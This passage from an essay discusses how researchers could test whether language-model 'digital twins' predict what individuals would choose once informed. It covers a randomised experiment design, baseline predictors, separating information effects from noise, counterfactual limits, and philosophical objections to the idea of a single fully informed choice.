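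This comparison can also show where information would change little. Chefs bought store-brand pantry staples 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the average consumer. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the probability of buying a national brand by only 2 percent on average. A twin that predicted a large switch to store brands for most groceries would probably be wrong.

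The bias comes from treating experts as informed versions of everyone else. Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that a brand's true benefits are the same for informed and uninformed consumers. But the shopper who remembers the recall may value reassurance more than a pharmacist does, even when both know the same facts. Pharmacists also know which facts matter and how to use them, so their purchases may overstate the effect of learning a single fact. Since pharmacists and other shoppers are different people, comparing them can't show which Bayer buyers would switch.

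The political scientist Larry Bartels used statistics to make a similar comparison among voters. His 1996 study, which he describes in *The Irrational Electorate*, covered the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated how voting varied with political information among people with similar social and demographic characteristics, then used this to calculate how each voter would have voted if fully informed. The actual votes fell about halfway between these estimates and what coin tosses would have produced.

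Bartels found that a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters. Scott Althaus made similar estimates for policy questions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, using surveys from 1988 and 1992. He found that the public could appear more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed.

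Such estimates treat every remaining difference between knowledgeable and less knowledgeable people of the same background as an effect of information. But people who follow politics may also have different values or stronger party loyalties, and they don't always know the relevant facts. In a 1988 survey that Bartels cites, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. He adds that such partisan errors are often most common among people who are generally well informed about politics. A twin that matched the estimates might therefore be predicting what politically engaged people think, rather than what the voter it models would think if she knew the inflation figures.

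The remaining stand-in for informed choice is whether the person later endorses or regrets what she chose. A researcher could ask the shopper a month later whether she is glad she bought Bayer. If her headaches went away, she may well say yes, although the store brand would have worked too. Bigger decisions can also change the person who judges them. Someone who moves to another city may come to love her life there, but might have been just as happy with her old life had she stayed. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses which preference should break the tie when a person's preferences differ in this way. Asking her afterwards doesn't answer that question, because she can only report the preferences she has after moving, not the ones she would have had if she had stayed.

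Of the four methods, informing people and asking again is the best for scoring predictions about individuals, because only it records what a particular person chooses after learning a stated set of facts. The others are useful as checks. For example, if shoppers who have read about the ingredient still buy Bayer far more often than pharmacists do, researchers should find out whether the shoppers misunderstood what they read, lacked some other fact, or wanted something different.

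### A test, step by step

Existing studies contain most of the parts of a good test, and researchers could combine them as follows.

1. Choose the decisions and write down the relevant facts for each. For aspirin, these might be that the two packages have the same active ingredient, dose and directions.
2. Build the twins from data that include people's beliefs about the products and their reasons for buying them. Then ask everyone to make a first choice, with real money at stake where possible.
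3. Have each twin predict the person's second choice under both conditions: once as if she had read the facts, and once as if she had read something irrelevant. Record both predictions as probabilities before anyone reads anything.
4. Randomly assign people to read the facts or an equally long text that has no bearing on the choice.
5. Give both groups the same short test of whether they understand the facts.
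6. Ask everyone to choose again, preferably after a few days, when they may feel less pressure to please the researcher.
7. Score the predictions for each group against its actual second choices, and compare the twins with simpler predictors.

Researchers can keep everyone who read the facts, including those who failed the test of understanding, and adjust the result. Dropping those who failed would leave only the more careful readers in the informed group, while the control group still contained everybody. Suppose the text raises the share of people who understand the facts from 10 to 90 percent, and the share who change their choice is 4 percentage points higher than with the irrelevant text. The estimated effect among people who understood because of the text is then 4 / 0.8, or 5 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the text affects choices only by improving understanding, and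 would be too high if some people switched just to please the researcher.

Researchers should compare the twins with four simpler predictors. These include the demographics-only baseline and the no-change baseline, which here repeats each person's first choice. A third is the model's own answer, meaning the same model's choice when given the facts but no information about the person. A twin that predicts no better than the model's own answer may just be repeating that answer about aspirin.

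Finally, the average informed answer predicts that each person will make the choice that was most common among other participants who read the facts. This baseline can be very hard to beat when most people who know the facts choose alike, as those who saw the dementia video did. A twin that beats the no-change baseline but not this one may have captured only how the facts affect people in general, which researchers could learn from a small experiment without twins.

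A twin's answer can differ a lot from the model's own answer without being any better. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) simulated clients deciding whether to accept a revised contract. When the model had detailed descriptions of invented clients, changing both the payment and the liability terms produced 17.25 percentage points more acceptances than changing the liability terms alone. Without the descriptions, changing both produced 15.5 points fewer. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the descriptions may not explain the whole reversal. The paper presents the results as ideas to test on people, and until someone does, we can't tell which ranking is right.

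### Separating the effect of information from noise

The control group is necessary because people change their choices even when they learn nothing. Suppose 500 people make 10 choices each, read the relevant facts, and then choose again. They change 12 percent of their choices, or 600 out of 5,000. A control group of the same size chooses twice without reading the facts and changes 8 percent, or 400. So we would expect about 400 of the 600 changes in the informed group anyway, and the facts account for a net increase of about 200. Researchers can't tell which changes the facts caused, because someone who switched because of the facts looks just like someone who would have switched anyway.

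Scoring the twins only on the 600 choices that changed would therefore be a mistake. If each choice has two options, a predictor that always predicts a switch gets all 600 right, even though it is wrong about the other 4,400. The no-change baseline would score zero on the same test despite being right about 88 percent of all the choices.

A twin could also do well on the 600 by recognising indecisive people. Suppose two twins, C and D, each flag 1,000 of the 5,000 choices in each group as those the facts would change. C mostly flags choices by people who often change their minds, while D mostly flags choices by people who hold a false belief that matters to them.

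| Choices | Changed with information | Changed without information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin C: 1,000 flagged | 320 | 280 | 40 |
| Twin C: 4,000 others | 280 | 120 | 160 |
| Twin D: 1,000 flagged | 240 | 80 | 160 |
| Twin D: 4,000 others | 360 | 320 | 40 |

Twin D predicts better than Twin C which choices change in response to information. Compared with the control group, the facts changed a net 16 percent of the choices that Twin D flagged and 1 percent of those it didn't. For Twin C, both figures are 4 percent, so its flags don't help identify who responds to information. Looking only at the informed people who switched would favor Twin C, because it flagged 320 of the 600 changes while Twin D flagged 240.

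If Twin D had to predict a switch for every choice it flagged, it would still be correct for only 78 percent of all the informed group's choices, compared with 88 percent for the no-change baseline, because 760 of the group's 1,000 flagged choices stayed the same. The twins should therefore give probabilities. A prediction that the shopper has a 24 percent chance of switching if she reads the facts, and an 8 percent chance if she doesn't, can be useful even though she will probably stay with Bayer.

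Ten choices by one person also provide less information than one choice each by ten people, since someone who wavers about aspirin may waver about batteries. The 4-point difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points if all the choices were independent, but about 2 points if changes by the same person had a correlation of 0.2. Comparing smaller groups, such as flagged and unflagged choices, would require more people unless the twins separated them as sharply as Twin D does.

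### What no experiment can check

Even a perfect experiment would leave part of the question open, because nobody can make the same choice both knowing and not knowing a fact. A digital twin can produce both choices, but an experiment reveals only one of them for each person. In *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, Laudy (2026) works out what researchers can still check. He treats each person as having two potential outcomes, which here are the person's second choice with and without the information.

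His framework has five levels of validation, numbered from 0 to 4:

- At level 0, researchers check whether the twins' answers have the same overall distribution as people's in each condition.
- At level 1, they repeat the check within subgroups, such as older people or those who hold a particular belief.
- At level 2, they compare each twin's prediction with that person's answer in the condition she was actually in.
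- At level 3, they compare the twins' average treatment effect with the one in a randomised experiment.
- At level 4, they test how much the conclusions depend on assumptions about how each person's two outcomes go together, and whether the twins wrongly show effects where none exist.

Researchers who score a digital twin's predictions against ordinary withheld answers observe only the uninformed condition. To trust its predictions of informed choices, they must assume that its accuracy carries over from one condition to the other. Laudy calls this assumption transportability, and warns that a simulator could predict every observed outcome perfectly and still be badly wrong about the unobserved ones. The randomised test reduces the need for this assumption by comparing predictions with real answers in both conditions. It can also show that the assumption fails, if the twins are accurate for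 the control group but not for the people who read the facts.

The test can establish the average effect of the facts and their effect on subgroups, including a subgroup identified using a twin, but not how each person's outcome with the facts relates to their outcome without them. Laudy gives an example in which a treatment raises the average outcome from 5 to 6. In one simulator, people who do well with the treatment would mostly have done well without it, and 87 percent of people benefit. In another, people who do well with it would tend to have done badly without it, and only 61 percent benefit while 39 percent are harmed. Both simulators match the outcomes in each condition, so no experiment of this kind can show which is right.

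The experiment with 500 people and 5,000 choices has the same problem. If the facts never prevent a change, they make a difference to 4 percent of the second choices. But facts can also prevent changes, as the dementia video apparently did. At the other extreme, the facts prevent all the changes that would have happened without them (8 percent of choices) and cause all the changes in the informed group (12 percent), so they make a difference to 20 percent. The true number could be anywhere from 200 to 1,000 choices, and the experiment would give the same result.

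Asking each person to choose before and after she learns the facts doesn't solve this, because she might have changed her mind in the meantime even without them. Laudy suggests using repeated measurements, or trials in which people go through both conditions, to check whether an assumed pairing is plausible. The shopper can't unlearn the ingredient, though, so the informed condition can't come first. Researchers could instead inform each person about five randomly chosen products and tell her nothing about the other five, which would at least show how much the same person's choices change in each condition. But someone who learns that store-brand aspirin is equivalent may draw conclusions about store-brand ibuprofen too.

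Laudy's paper is theoretical, and he writes that no simulator based on a language model has yet passed all the checks for a specific causal question.

### Whether there is a single informed choice

Some philosophers would object to the test because a person may not have one informed choice for a twin to predict. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues against the view that what is good for a person depends on what she would prefer if fully informed. To compare all the lives open to her, she would presumably have to know what it is like to live each of them. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by Gwern, outlines two ways Sobel considers for her to do this. She could experience the lives one after another, but she would know too much to experience the later ones as an ordinary person would. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but her judgements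 at different times might contradict one another.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Whichever life someone chooses, she will come to value some of what it contains, and so will become a different person than if she had chosen the other. It isn't clear which of these people should compare the two lives. In a passage that Fumagalli quotes, Rosati also doubts that the actual person "would recognize as authoritative" the judgements of a fully informed person. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reports Sobel's claim that a person's limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If Sobel is right, removing those limitations may remove part of what makes her preferences hers.

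Smaller choices can raise similar problems. A shopper who reads that the tablets are identical may then dismiss a warning about the recall, but if she reads about the recall first, she may distrust the claim that they are identical. "The store brand contains the same drug" and "Bayer charges you $4.30 extra for the same drug" support the same conclusion, but the second might make her angry enough to switch. If she has had a bad reaction to a cheap medicine, she may also know something about what is at stake for her that no leaflet conveys.

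Researchers can reply by testing the effect of much less than full information. They can fix the set of facts, present them in several ways to randomly chosen groups, and report the spread of results. Suppose they use a written list and a pharmacist's video, each with the recall mentioned either first or last, and 52, 55, 58 and 61 percent of Bayer buyers switch across the four versions. If only 8 percent of the control group switch, the facts clearly matter much more than the presentation, and a twin can reasonably aim to predict a switch rate of 52 to 61 percent. If the shares instead ranged from 20 to 75 percent, scoring the twin against any one of them as the informed choice would be misleading.

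*Against utilitarianism* quotes Murphy making a similar point about the philosophical theory, that a more modest information requirement might escape Sobel and Rosati's criticisms. Gwern adds that Sobel's argument depends on the informed judge never making a mistake, which is more than anyone expects of a moral theory's other judges. A commenter on the post accepts that differently informed versions of a person might disagree, and suggests that the options may then be incomparable. If so, a good twin should report that the answer depends on the presentation, and a confident prediction would be an error.

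On this reply, a successful prediction would show only what the shopper chooses after learning these facts in one of these ways, which may differ from what is best for her or what she would choose if she knew everything. Somebody also has to decide which facts are relevant. Critics whom Fumagalli discusses call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative". That criticism applies to a short list of facts too, although other people can see the list and object to it. The spread also describes groups rather than individuals, because each participant sees the facts for the first time only once, and two presentations with the same average could still lead different people to switch.

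The reply works best for choices like the aspirin purchase, where a few sentences can convey most of what matters and the shopper is much the same person after reading them. It works less well for a patient imagining life with a serious disability, even if she watches a video. Someone choosing between a religious and a secular life may be able to learn much of what she needs to know only by living one of them, and researchers can't randomly assign her to live both before she chooses.
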